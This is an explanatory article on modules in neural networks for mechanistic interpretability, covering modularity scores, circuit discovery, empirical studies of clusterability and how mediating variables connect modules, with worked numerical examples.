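# Modules in neural networks and how they interact: mediating variables, one-way and two-way dependence

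## Neural networks, circuits and the search for separate parts

A module in a neural network is a part whose pieces affect one another much more than they affect the rest of the network. Researchers look for modules to help them understand how trained networks work internally, an effort called mechanistic interpretability. Training sets a network's internals by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, so researchers have to identify any separate parts afterward. If the network does consist of modules, a researcher can study each one almost alone and then study the few values through which they affect one another, called mediating variables. How separate two modules are depends largely on how many mediating variables connect them and whether influence runs through those variables in one direction or both.

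### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network transforms numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives by multiplying them by weights, adding, and applying a simple nonlinear function. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers learned during training, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations, and they change with the input. A neuron is a unit that holds one activation.

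A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show how it works. In this example, the inputs are 2 and 1. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 0.5 and 1. Both apply ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output weights are 3 and 1.

- First neuron: max(0, 1 × 2 − 1 × 1) = 1
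- Second neuron: max(0, 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 2
- Output: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

Any other input would meet the same six weights. The activations 1 and 2 belong to this input only.

Modern language models are mostly transformers, and their layers have a little more structure. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token's position. That list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel: every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. For one layer, leaving out some rescaling,

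stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output is the sum of the contributions of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For the position it updates, a head computes a list of numbers called the query and compares it with a list called the key from each position it can draw on. The better the match, the larger the share of that position's information in the head's output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Like the small network above, it multiplies, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies again. An MLP layer that computed the 5 above would add it to whatever number the stream already held.

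Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the output of a head in the second layer is still there in the ninth. Components far apart can therefore affect each other directly, so the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of layers.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. To find one, researchers draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and then test which edges the behaviour depends on.

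The basic test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the small network, setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. On the inputs 3 and 1, the two neurons take the values 2 and 2.5 and the output is 8.5. Copying that 2 into the first neuron during the original run raises the output from 5 to 8, so 3 of the 3.5 points of difference between the two runs pass through the first neuron. The remaining 0.5 passes through the second. The two effects sum to the full difference because the last step only adds. In deeper networks, the joint effect of changing two parts can differ from the sum of their separate effects, a difference called an interaction effect.

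Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned patching into a search procedure. They tested it on several behaviours, including one in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. The procedure works backwards from the output, overwriting one connection at a time with its value on a second set of sentences that do not favour any such number. If the model's predictions shift by less than a chosen threshold, the procedure leaves that connection overwritten. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

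One behaviour needs only two thousandths of the network on sentences of one form, but this does not establish that those connections are a separable part. The figure does not measure how strongly the rest of the network acts on the components involved when the text is about something else, or how many other behaviours use them. The circuit found also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing values. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from real inputs, since zeros and averages can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. Yet on two tiny transformers whose algorithm was known, their procedure did poorly with values from real inputs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

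### Counting the interactions

Researchers look for modules as well as circuits because modules would leave far fewer possible interactions to study. Among 1,000 units there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the units fall into ten modules of 100, each module has 4,950 internal pairs, which makes 49,500 in all. If the modules also form a chain and each passes three values to the next, there are 27 mediating variables. Even if every one of them affected all 100 units of the next module, that would add only 2,700 pairs. The total would be 52,200, about a tenth of the original number.

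Some effects appear only when three units change together, and modules reduce the number of triples to test even more than the number of pairs. The 1,000 units form about 166 million triples, of which only 1.6 million lie inside the ten modules. Testing every combination is infeasible in real networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a language model that is small by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters, but those parameters form more than two quadrillion pairs.

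All of this assumes that modules affect each other either through only a few variables or too weakly to matter. If every unit affected every other unit a little, and these small effects added up to a large one, dividing the units into groups of 100 would save no work.

### From Simon's building to trained networks

The idea that a complex system can have almost independent parts is much older than current neural networks. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called this property near-decomposability and illustrated it with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature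 is even throughout the building.

Simon drew two propositions from such cases. In the short run, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the other parts. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building. He also expressed near decomposability mathematically, using a table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. When cubicles in the same room are listed next to each other, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit, epsilon.

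The table's pattern of strong interaction inside blocks and weak interaction between them carries over to neural networks better than the account of time does, because a forward pass has no hours or days in which a module could settle before affecting the others. Like the single thermometer reading, a mediating variable is a summary through which one part affects another. In the building, the summary arises by itself as heat evens out, but nothing comparable forces a network to pass only a few values from one module to the next.

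Simon also warned against identifying parts by their position. He defined hierarchy in social systems by who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom, and remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. The same caution applies to a transformer, because the residual stream connects distant layers.

Simon explained why systems might have this structure with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. The other's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon did not want anyone to take this figure seriously for biology, but he thought complex forms have time to evolve only if they are made of stable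 smaller forms. This probably does not apply to trained networks, because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes all the weights a little at every step, and an interruption does not undo the training already done.

Simon himself noted that complex systems without such a structure may largely escape human observation and understanding. If so, the parts people have found so far are weak evidence that the rest of a system has parts too, because people would tend to miss anything without them.

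Modularity in networks therefore needed its own explanation. In 2022 a team formed at the research programme AI Safety Camp and mentored by the researcher John Wentworth began publishing *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong about how to measure modularity and which pressures favour it in systems that learn. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) later gave a formal argument on the second question in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the fact that many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of such models, predicts that training favours solutions with more freedom to vary the parameters without changing the function. If two modules do not interact, varying the parameters of one does not reduce the freedom in the other, so the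 two amounts add, whereas some freedom may be lost if the modules interact. Training should therefore tend to find weakly interacting modules.

This argument is heuristic and applies only when all else is equal. It could fail if real tasks have no good modular solutions, or if modularity reduces the freedom in the parameters for some other reason.

### What remains unsolved

In practice, the first obstacle in studying a trained network is choosing what to count as a part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decompose the network, describe what the components do, and check the descriptions. The obvious candidates for components are the parts that engineers built in, but single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

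A network with mixed neurons can still have separate parts that a neuron-by-neuron search misses. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then tested whether ablation could damage one task and spare another, and the reverse. In one type of network, assigning neurons to tasks by their activity scored 0.00 on an index of this two-way separation, and searching for a better assignment raised the score only to 0.08. Searching for subspaces, which are combinations of neurons, raised it to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the combinations did not have to be at right angles. The two tasks in this comparison had no computation in common, and the method requires specifying in advance which functions to separate, so it does not provide a way to find all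 the parts of a language model.

The most popular way to look for unknown pieces is sparse dictionary learning. It trains a second, wide network to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues list many problems with it. In a 2024 experiment, replacing activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million directions worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The method also describes activations, rather than the weights and nonlinear functions that do the computing. And it relies on the idea of a feature, which has no satisfactory formal definition in the field.

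In the newer survey, Barez and colleagues treat these matters as unsettled. They point out that a substitute network can produce the same outputs by a different route, so a mechanism in the substitute may be missing from the original. They also note that some explanations cover only some of the causes of a behaviour, and that some methods need computation that grows too fast for the largest models. Careful researchers can misunderstand even small networks. For networks trained on group operations, which generalise addition, one team published an explanation in 2023, a second team called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and a third team found both incomplete in 2025.

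*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) focuses on when a split of a network exists, a more basic question than how to split it. Researchers have sometimes divided a classifier into a submodel for each class without losing accuracy on the test data. But average accuracy can hold steady while answers near the boundary between two classes become inconsistent, so it is a poor test of whether the network really had separate parts.

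Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. If it did, they write, nobody could split it into separable functional units. They add in a footnote that this presupposes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The pieces they found in their language model's attention layers typically span several heads, which is another reason not to treat the architecture's own divisions as module boundaries.

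## What makes a group of activations a module

To test whether a group of activations is a module, a researcher has to decide how to measure an effect and what counts as a piece. Researchers use several definitions, which give different results on both simple examples and trained networks.

### Counting connections

Many studies treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and borrow a score from research on social and biological networks. The Q score, which Girvan and Newman proposed, compares the share of edges that lie inside modules with the share one would expect if edges joined the same nodes at random. For a graph with m edges,

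Q = sum over modules of [ e/m − (d/2m)² ].

Here e is the number of edges inside a module, and d is the sum of its nodes' degrees. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it.

Take six nodes, A to F. A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and an edge between C and D joins the triangles, which makes seven edges in all. Different groupings of the same graph score very differently:

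- The two triangles: 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36
- The pairs AB, CD and EF: 3/7 − [(4/14)² + (6/14)² + (4/14)²] = 0.08
- All six nodes together: 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0
- ABD and CEF: 2 × [1/7 − (7/14)²] = −0.21

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) point out in *Clustering units in neural networks* that without the subtracted term, the best grouping would always be a single module containing every node. They also caution that random joining is a natural baseline for graphs where an edge either exists or does not, but not obviously for the parts of a neural network. When connections differ in strength, sums of weights replace the edge counts. Six nodes can be grouped in only 203 ways, so a computer can try them all. For large graphs, nobody knows a fast way to find the best grouping, so programs look for a good one instead.

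The normalised cut looks at the edges that leave each module. It divides their total weight by the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, and adds up the results. For the two triangles this gives 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29, and lower values mean better separation. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, offer an intuitive reading. Pick a module at random, then pick one of the edge ends in it, with heavier edges more likely. The chance that this edge leads out of the module is the normalised cut divided by the number of modules, here 1/7. (Some papers halve the sum, among them *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), so their values need doubling before a comparison.)

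A low normalised cut can be misleading because it may not reflect how most of the network is organised. Filan and colleagues sometimes got values near zero because a few small groups of neurons had almost lost their connections to the rest of the network. They retrained those networks until the problem went away.

### Counting nodes instead of edges

Both scores also miss a difference between graphs that matters a great deal for interpretability. In one graph, C connects to D, E and F, so all three edges between the triangles start at C. In another, the three edges run from A to D, from B to E and from C to F.

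| Connection between the triangles | Crossing edges | Q | Normalised cut | Nodes to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1 |
| C to D, E and F | 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A to D, B to E, C to F | 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3 |

The last column gives the node-connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal leaves no path between what remains of the two parts. Removing C is enough if all three edges start there, but if the edges share no nodes, removing any two nodes leaves at least one edge.

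If influence runs from left to right, the right-hand triangle in the second graph receives a single value, the activation of C, and uses it in three places. A researcher who knows that value knows everything that passes between the modules. In the third graph, the researcher would need to know three values. Node-connectivity therefore corresponds to the number of values passed between modules, whereas edge counts also depend on how often the receiving module uses each value. The 2024 argument about free parameters by Bushnaq and colleagues also supports counting nodes, because each mediating node adds one condition that a change to its module must meet to leave the other module undisturbed.

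A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), accordingly defines modules as parts of an interaction graph with low node-connectivity to the rest. The graph's nodes are features, which are directions in a layer's activations, and each edge is weighted by the average estimated effect of one feature on another in the next layer. Calculating node-connectivity on such a graph requires too much computation, so the paper instead uses a score like Q with logarithmic edge weights and calls the result a first proof of concept.

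If node-connectivity is taken literally, a barely noticeable connection counts as much as a strong one. Few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so almost every node would belong to the interface unless the researcher first decided which effects are small enough to ignore.

### Why weights are a poor guide to effects

Each of these scores is only as good as the graph it is computed from, and most studies have built the graph from weights. The AI Safety Camp team that worked on modularity in 2022 thought this was a mistake. A neuron usually adds a constant, called a bias, before it applies its nonlinear function. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron computes max(0, 3x + 2y − 6), where x and y always lie between 0 and 1. The sum never exceeds −1, so the neuron always outputs zero and no information passes through it. But a graph built only from weights would show two strong connections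 into this neuron, and perhaps strong ones out of it. The graph that Filan and colleagues used encodes all the weights and none of the biases.

Strong connections can also cancel out. If one module sends the same value along two paths, and the receiving module subtracts one from the other, the value has no effect even though the weights are large.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes. But it does change the weight graph, where the neuron is now connected more strongly to the neurons before it and more weakly to those after it, so a clustering program could also put it in a different module.

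For some architectures, it is unclear what the edge weights should be. In networks for images, a connection between two channels is a small grid of numbers, and Filan and colleagues sum their absolute values to get one edge weight. In a transformer, how much one position affects another through an attention head depends on the text, so no fixed weight describes the connection. The 2022 team saw no deep justification for any of the existing ways to convert a network's parameters into edge weights. They still expected weight-based scores to correlate with real modularity in many networks, but did not accept them as a definition.

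### Shared information and communication

If modules are about what parts of a network tell each other, information theory seems a natural place to look. The mutual information between two activations B and C is the number of bits that the value of one reveals about the other:

I(B; C) = sum over b and c of P(b) P(c | b) log₂ [ P(c | b) / P(c) ].

The camp team used an example to show why this does not work on its own. A network counts the ducks in a picture and also counts the shadows, using entirely separate neurons for the two counts. Ducks cast shadows, so the counts still rise and fall together. In a simplified version, half of the pictures contain a duck, half contain a shadow, and the two detectors agree on nine pictures out of ten. Their mutual information is then 0.53 bits, although neither detector has any effect on the other.

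Mutual information between two parts of a network, conditioned on the input, does not show whether one part uses the other. The input determines every activation, so once it is known, no activation gives further information about another. Suppose B divides the input by three and C adds B's result to the input. If the input is 12, B is 4 and C is 16. C uses B, but their mutual information given the input is zero.

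The team's answer was to intervene. Run the network on the training data and record the values that B takes. Then run it again, but on each input replace B's value with one drawn at random from the record, and observe how C responds. In effect this is activation patching with a random other input. The proposed measure is

exchange from B to C = sum over b and c of P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ],

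where do(b) means that the experimenter has set B to the value b. P(c) has to describe the altered runs too, because these can produce values of C that never occur in normal use.

In the division example, suppose the input is 3 or 6 equally often, so B is normally 1 or 2 and C is normally 4 or 8. If the experimenter sets B to 1 or 2 at random, C is 4 or 7 when B is 1, and 5 or 8 when B is 2. B can be worked out from C, so the exchange is one bit. Changing the duck count at random has no effect on the shadow count, so the exchange there is zero.

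The measure is based on intuition rather than proof. The team had checked it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses, and was unsure how to handle parts that exchange information in both directions. The measure also scores only one pair of parts, not a whole network. To find modules, the team suggested computing the exchange across every division of the network into two parts, choosing the division with the least exchange, and dividing the average exchange by this minimum. Very small parts send little information simply because they are small, so the method would need a correction for size, which the team had not worked out. The number of divisions grows from 31 for six nodes to more than nine quintillion for 64 neurons, so in practice one would have to sample divisions or search with a substitute that is faster to compute. The substitutes the team considered included the old weight-based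 scores.

### Similar inputs and similar effects

Measures built on weights detect structural modules, which are groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them, while measures built on activations detect functional modules, which are parts that do different jobs. A network can have structural modules without functional ones. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested this on networks made of two densely connected halves, varying the links between the halves from a single connection in each direction up to dense connectivity. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an early version of their paper, they trained these networks on a task with clearly defined sub-tasks. Any graph score would find two modules when there are few links, but the later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), reports that this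 structure did not generally guarantee specialised halves, except at extreme levels of separation.

Identifying functional modules requires a way to tell when two neurons have the same function. Lange and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measures. Upstream measures compare what drives the neurons, for example whether their activations rise and fall together across inputs. Downstream measures compare the neurons' effects, for example whether they change the same outputs.

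Grouping neurons by their inputs can give different groups than grouping them by their effects. Suppose that in a network that reads digits, neurons 1 and 2 respond to a loop, and neurons 3 and 4 respond to a vertical stroke. Neurons 1 and 3 raise the score for "9", while neurons 2 and 4 lower the score for "1". The groups are then {1, 2} and {3, 4} by input, but {1, 3} and {2, 4} by effect.

Lange and colleagues found the same in trained networks. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. For each layer, they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in eight ways, four upstream and four downstream, and grouped the neurons under each measure by maximising Q. The upstream groupings mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream ones, but the two sets had little in common. Training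 made them only slightly more alike. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part is not evidence of anything the networks had learned.

Their experiments also showed that a high Q can be misleading. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, raised Q more than any other setting they tried. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, neurons became near-copies of one another, presumably because a copy could stand in for a neuron that was switched off. Near-copies form tight clusters, but Lange and colleagues concede that this has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "module". Neurons in the same layer of these networks are not connected to each other, so the members of such a cluster do not affect one another.

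One of their downstream measures is closer to the definition of a module by mutual effects. It uses the second derivative of the loss, the error that training reduces, with respect to two activations. This measures how much the effect of one activation depends on the value of the other, so it is the interaction effect for very small changes. If the loss is h₁h₂ + h₃, the second derivative is 1 for h₁ and h₂ and 0 for every other pair. If h₁ and h₂ both start at 1, raising either one to 2 adds 1 to the loss and raising both adds 3, so the interaction effect is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Raising h₃ from 1 to 2 also adds 1, but that effect doesn't depend on h₁ or h₂.

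### Neurons, rotations and other combinations

The modules described so far have mostly been groups of neurons. Because of mixed neurons, the camp team considered defining modules as subspaces instead. Saha and colleagues tested that idea directly in recurrent networks, at three levels.

Two neurons are enough to illustrate the levels. Let x be a quantity that matters for one task and y a quantity that matters for another.

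- **Neurons:** the first neuron holds x and the second holds y, so removing either neuron damages only one task.
- **Rotation:** the first neuron holds x + y and the second holds x − y. Removing either damages both tasks, but turning the axes by 45 degrees recovers x and y.
- **Linear map:** the first neuron holds x + y and the second holds y. No rotation gives x on one axis and y on the other, but subtracting the second activation from the first recovers x.

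Each level includes the one before it, since relabelling neurons is a special case of a rotation, and a rotation is a special case of a linear map. (Saha and colleagues limit how strongly the linear map may stretch some directions relative to others.)

For a given pair of tasks, one method trains a map that divides the activations into three blocks: one for each task and a remainder. A linear readout of each task's block must be enough to do that task. The ablation test then runs the recurrent network on new trials, sets one block to zero at every time step, converts the result back into ordinary activations and lets the network continue. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy (on the task whose block was zeroed) minus the larger of the two unintended drops (on the other task), or zero if the difference is negative.

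In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal for which to report. Accuracy was 87.2% on both judgements. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion but only to 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block cut accuracy to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The score is the smaller drop on a block's own judgement minus the larger drop on the other judgement, or 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Searching by neurons or by rotations, instead of with the linear map, gave scores near zero.

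For networks trained on 11 tasks, the right level for finding modules depended on the nonlinear function. In networks that used tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, two unrelated tasks scored 0.00 by neuron but 0.47 by linear map. In networks that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the same tasks scored 0.59 by neuron, 0.73 by rotation and 0.70 by linear map. Someone who looked only at neurons would conclude that the softplus networks have modules and the tanh networks don't, although both kinds do all 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy.

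A flexible enough map might create a separation that was not there before. Saha and colleagues tested for this on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps scored 0.261, while random maps that stretched the activations exactly as much scored 0.0009 on average, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, when two of the 11 tasks shared their core computation, with even the best linear map scoring no more than about 0.05.

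In the same networks, a direction can carry a lot of information that the network barely uses. Activity along the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion evidence accounts for 77% of the variation in that strength, but removing the direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A search for directions that carry information about motion would therefore have found one with little effect on accuracy.

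The score can be low even for separate modules if one depends on the other. Suppose module 2 needs a result from module 1, but not the reverse. Removing module 2 damages only its own task, while removing module 1 damages both. If each drop is 0.4, the score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the same as if the two were completely mixed. A low score therefore does not by itself rule out modules, because a pair with a narrow one-way interface can fail this test.

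Saha and colleagues also found some evidence in larger models, but it is weaker because they did not use ablation there. They checked whether nearby points in a subspace shared the intended property. In Swin-Base, a transformer for images, images close together in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share a style as images close together in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1, close to chance, with a choice among single neurons. Syntax and meaning separated similarly in language models. These results show that the information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately.

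### How modular trained networks are

The first systematic comparisons used weights. Filan and colleagues trained networks on small images, removed up to 90% of the weights, and compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. They needed this control because any uneven set of weights will form some clusters. In one set of runs, they trained ten networks with dropout on handwritten digits and divided each network into ten groups. All ten networks had a lower normalised cut than any of 320 shuffled copies.

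The difference was reliable but not large. About 67% of the connection weight at a typical group's neurons led out of the group (the average score divided by the number of groups), compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. Without dropout, the figure was 71%. Dropout produces near-copies of neurons, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to separate functions.

Larger image classifiers also had a lower normalised cut than nearly all of their shuffled copies, but a mid-sized network typically did so only when it was trained with dropout and some of its weights were removed. In another experiment, some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, a task suited to processing each half separately. Others were shown two digits of the same class and only had to name that class. The networks that added digits stood out more from their shuffled copies, but their normalised cut was no lower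 than that of the others.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) measures separation in absolute terms with a score, C, which is the share of a layer's squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster. With k clusters, a random division gives about 1/k. A network trained on small photographs reached 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. The language model Pythia-70m also reached 0.60 with two clusters, but only 0.24 with four, slightly below chance (0.25). The paper calls the clusters in such networks highly enmeshed.

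This is consistent with the earlier results, because a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies and still have most of its connections between clusters. Both studies used weights and single neurons, so neither could have detected the kind of modules that Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks.

Golechha and colleagues then trained for separation by adding a loss term that rewards a high C. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m reached a C of 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four. A small transformer learned addition with remainders while all its components became completely clusterable. It apparently used the same algorithm as an ordinary network trained on that task, so the weights can become much more separate without the algorithm changing.

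The benefits for researchers are mixed. In the network for small photographs, the circuits for the ten classes became smaller. Those in an ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average. The penalised connections made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so removing them cannot explain the difference, and the circuits must have changed in other ways.

However, the clusters did not become more specialised. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had reported that clusters learned disjoint circuits for the ten classes. The 2025 paper confirms that individual clusters can be both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class such as trucks, but it also finds that clusters in ordinary networks specialised just as much. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised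 with or without the extra training, and the separated model performed worse.

One likely reason is that C applies to one weight matrix at a time. In the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments, the extra term separated only the MLP matrices. Attention heads could still read from the whole residual stream and mix what the clusters had written to it. A cluster with almost no connections to the other clusters within a layer may still interact strongly with them through the rest of the model.

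Graphs built from effects between features avoid some of these problems, but they have not yet revealed clear modules in language models. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq et al.) reports that its method produced sparse, modular graphs for toy models but was much less useful for language models.

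## The mediating variables that connect two modules

Even when a network is divided well into modules, one module usually still influences another. It does so through particular activations, called its mediating variables. The number of these variables and the information they carry determine how much a researcher has to know about one module to understand the other.

### A network with two modules

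Four weights are enough for an example. Module 1 receives an input x₁ and module 2 receives an input x₂. Each computes one hidden activation and one output:

module 1: h = a x₁, y₁ = b h

module 2: g = c x₂, y₂ = d g.

All four weights are 1, and the two inputs vary independently. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 5, then h and y₁ are 2, and g and y₂ are 5. Nothing in module 1 affects module 2. Now let module 2 add a multiple of h to its output:

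y₂ = d g + w h.

The new weight w is a connecting weight because it links an activation in module 1 to one in module 2. With w = 0.5, y₂ rises from 5 to 6, and h becomes a mediating variable. The dependence is one-way because no change to x₂, c or d can alter h or y₁.

For the general case, Bushnaq and colleagues assign every direction in the network's activations to one of two modules. They sort the parameters into those inside module 1, those inside module 2 and those that connect the two. The mediating variables v₁, …, vₘ are the activations inside module 1 that directly affect activations inside module 2 through nonzero connecting weights. The input x₁ also changes y₂, but only by changing h, so it does not count as another mediating variable.

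A module's interface consists of its inputs, its outputs and its mediating variables. For module 1 these are x₁, y₁ and h, which are all of its activations. A module with 100 hidden neurons, three of them mediating variables, would have the other 97 in its interior. Changes to the interior that leave the whole interface unchanged on every input don't affect the rest of the network, which is why the interface matters for the argument about free parameters.

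### Why a narrow interface helps

Once the weights are fixed, the activations of module 2 depend only on its own inputs and the mediating variables:

activations of module 2 = F(x₂, v₁, …, vₘ).

In the example, knowing that h is 2 and x₂ is 5 is enough to work out that y₂ is 6. It makes no difference whether h is 2 because a = 1 and x₁ = 2, or because a = 4 and x₁ = 0.5. The calculation would be the same if a million neurons computed h.

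This property lets a researcher test whether a list of mediating variables is complete. The researcher patches the values of all the listed variables from a run on one input into a run on another. If the list is complete, module 2 will behave exactly as if module 1 had received the first input. Suppose the first run has x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1, and the second has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. Copying h = 6 into the second run gives y₂ = 5 + 3 = 8, the same result as running the network on x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5. If module 2 also used an activation of module 1 that the researcher had overlooked, the two results would generally differ.

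The number of mediating variables also determines how many cases there are to examine. If each variable has ten settings, covering every combination for a given input to module 2 takes 1,000 runs with three variables and ten billion runs with ten.

Even with a narrow interface, predicting y₂ on a new input requires the value of h, so a researcher has to run module 1 or explain how it computes h. But the researcher can explain where h comes from separately from what module 2 does with it, and a mistake in one explanation need not make the other wrong.

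### Mediators and correlates

The term "mediating variable" is narrower than "mediator" in causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies that method to neural networks, where any node on a path from input to output can be a mediator, including a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. In the example, g is a mediator because x₂ affects y₂ through it, but it is not a mediating variable because it lies inside module 2 and carries nothing between the modules.

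Which variables count as mediating variables therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between the modules. If the researcher assigns h to module 2 instead, x₁ affects module 2 through h, and h affects module 1 through y₁. The new boundary turns a one-way dependence into a two-way dependence, even though the network is the same.

Activations in separate modules can also correlate just because their inputs do, like the duck and shadow counts. In the running example the inputs are independent, which rules this out, but y₁ still has a misleading correlation with y₂. Because y₁ is a copy of h, it predicts y₂ exactly as well as h does. If x₁ and x₂ vary equally widely and w is 0.5, the activations compare as follows.

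| Activation | Module | Correlation with y₂ | Change in y₂ when the activation rises by 1 | Mediating variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | yes |
| y₁ | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | no |
| g | 2 | 0.89 | 1 | no |

Only an intervention distinguishes h from y₁. For the same reason, Mueller and colleagues warn that probing, which trains a classifier to predict a concept from a network's activations, may produce many false positives.

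### Counting mediating variables

Suppose module 2 receives two neurons of module 1, h₁ and h₂, but only in the combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. There are two mediating variables if we count neurons, but only one if we count directions. Counting directions is more useful because changes to h₁ and h₂ affect module 2 only if they change the combination. For example, raising h₁ by 4 and lowering h₂ by 3 has no effect on module 2.

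If module 2 has several receiving neurons, the connecting weights form a matrix W with one row per receiving neuron and one column per sending neuron. The rank of W is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. It equals the number of independent directions to which module 2 can respond. A matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. Changing 1.6 to 1.5 raises the rank to 2. Rows in trained networks are almost never exact multiples of each other, so here too the researcher has to choose which differences to ignore.

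The weights alone can also overstate the number of mediating variables. If h₁ and h₂ are equal on every training input, they carry one signal, even if W has rank 2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore refer to "approximately independent" nodes in the interface. For linear connections, a precise count that includes copies of a signal only once is the dimension of the space spanned by the vectors W h(x) over all training inputs x, where h(x) lists the sending activations.

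Ablation can miss a connection when the mediating variable has copies. If module 2 uses the larger of two equal, positive activations, setting either one to zero changes nothing, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time will find no mediating variable. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues note that ablating one attention head can cause others to compensate, so the measured effect may understate what the head normally contributes.

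A single quantity is sometimes represented along more than one direction. Mueller and colleagues give the example of language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. One coordinate usually leaves two possible positions on the circle, so both coordinates are needed to determine the position. The natural unit in this case is the two-dimensional subspace rather than each direction separately.

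One direction can also carry several quantities. Let v = 10p + q, where p and q are digits from 0 to 9. This variable can take 100 values, so it carries about 6.6 bits if all are equally likely, nearly as much as seven on-off neurons. Someone who knows that v is 47 can still predict module 2, but explaining the prediction requires discovering that 47 stands for a 4 and a 7. The number of mediating variables measures how many values have to stay the same to leave module 2 undisturbed, but it is a poor measure of how hard those values are to interpret.

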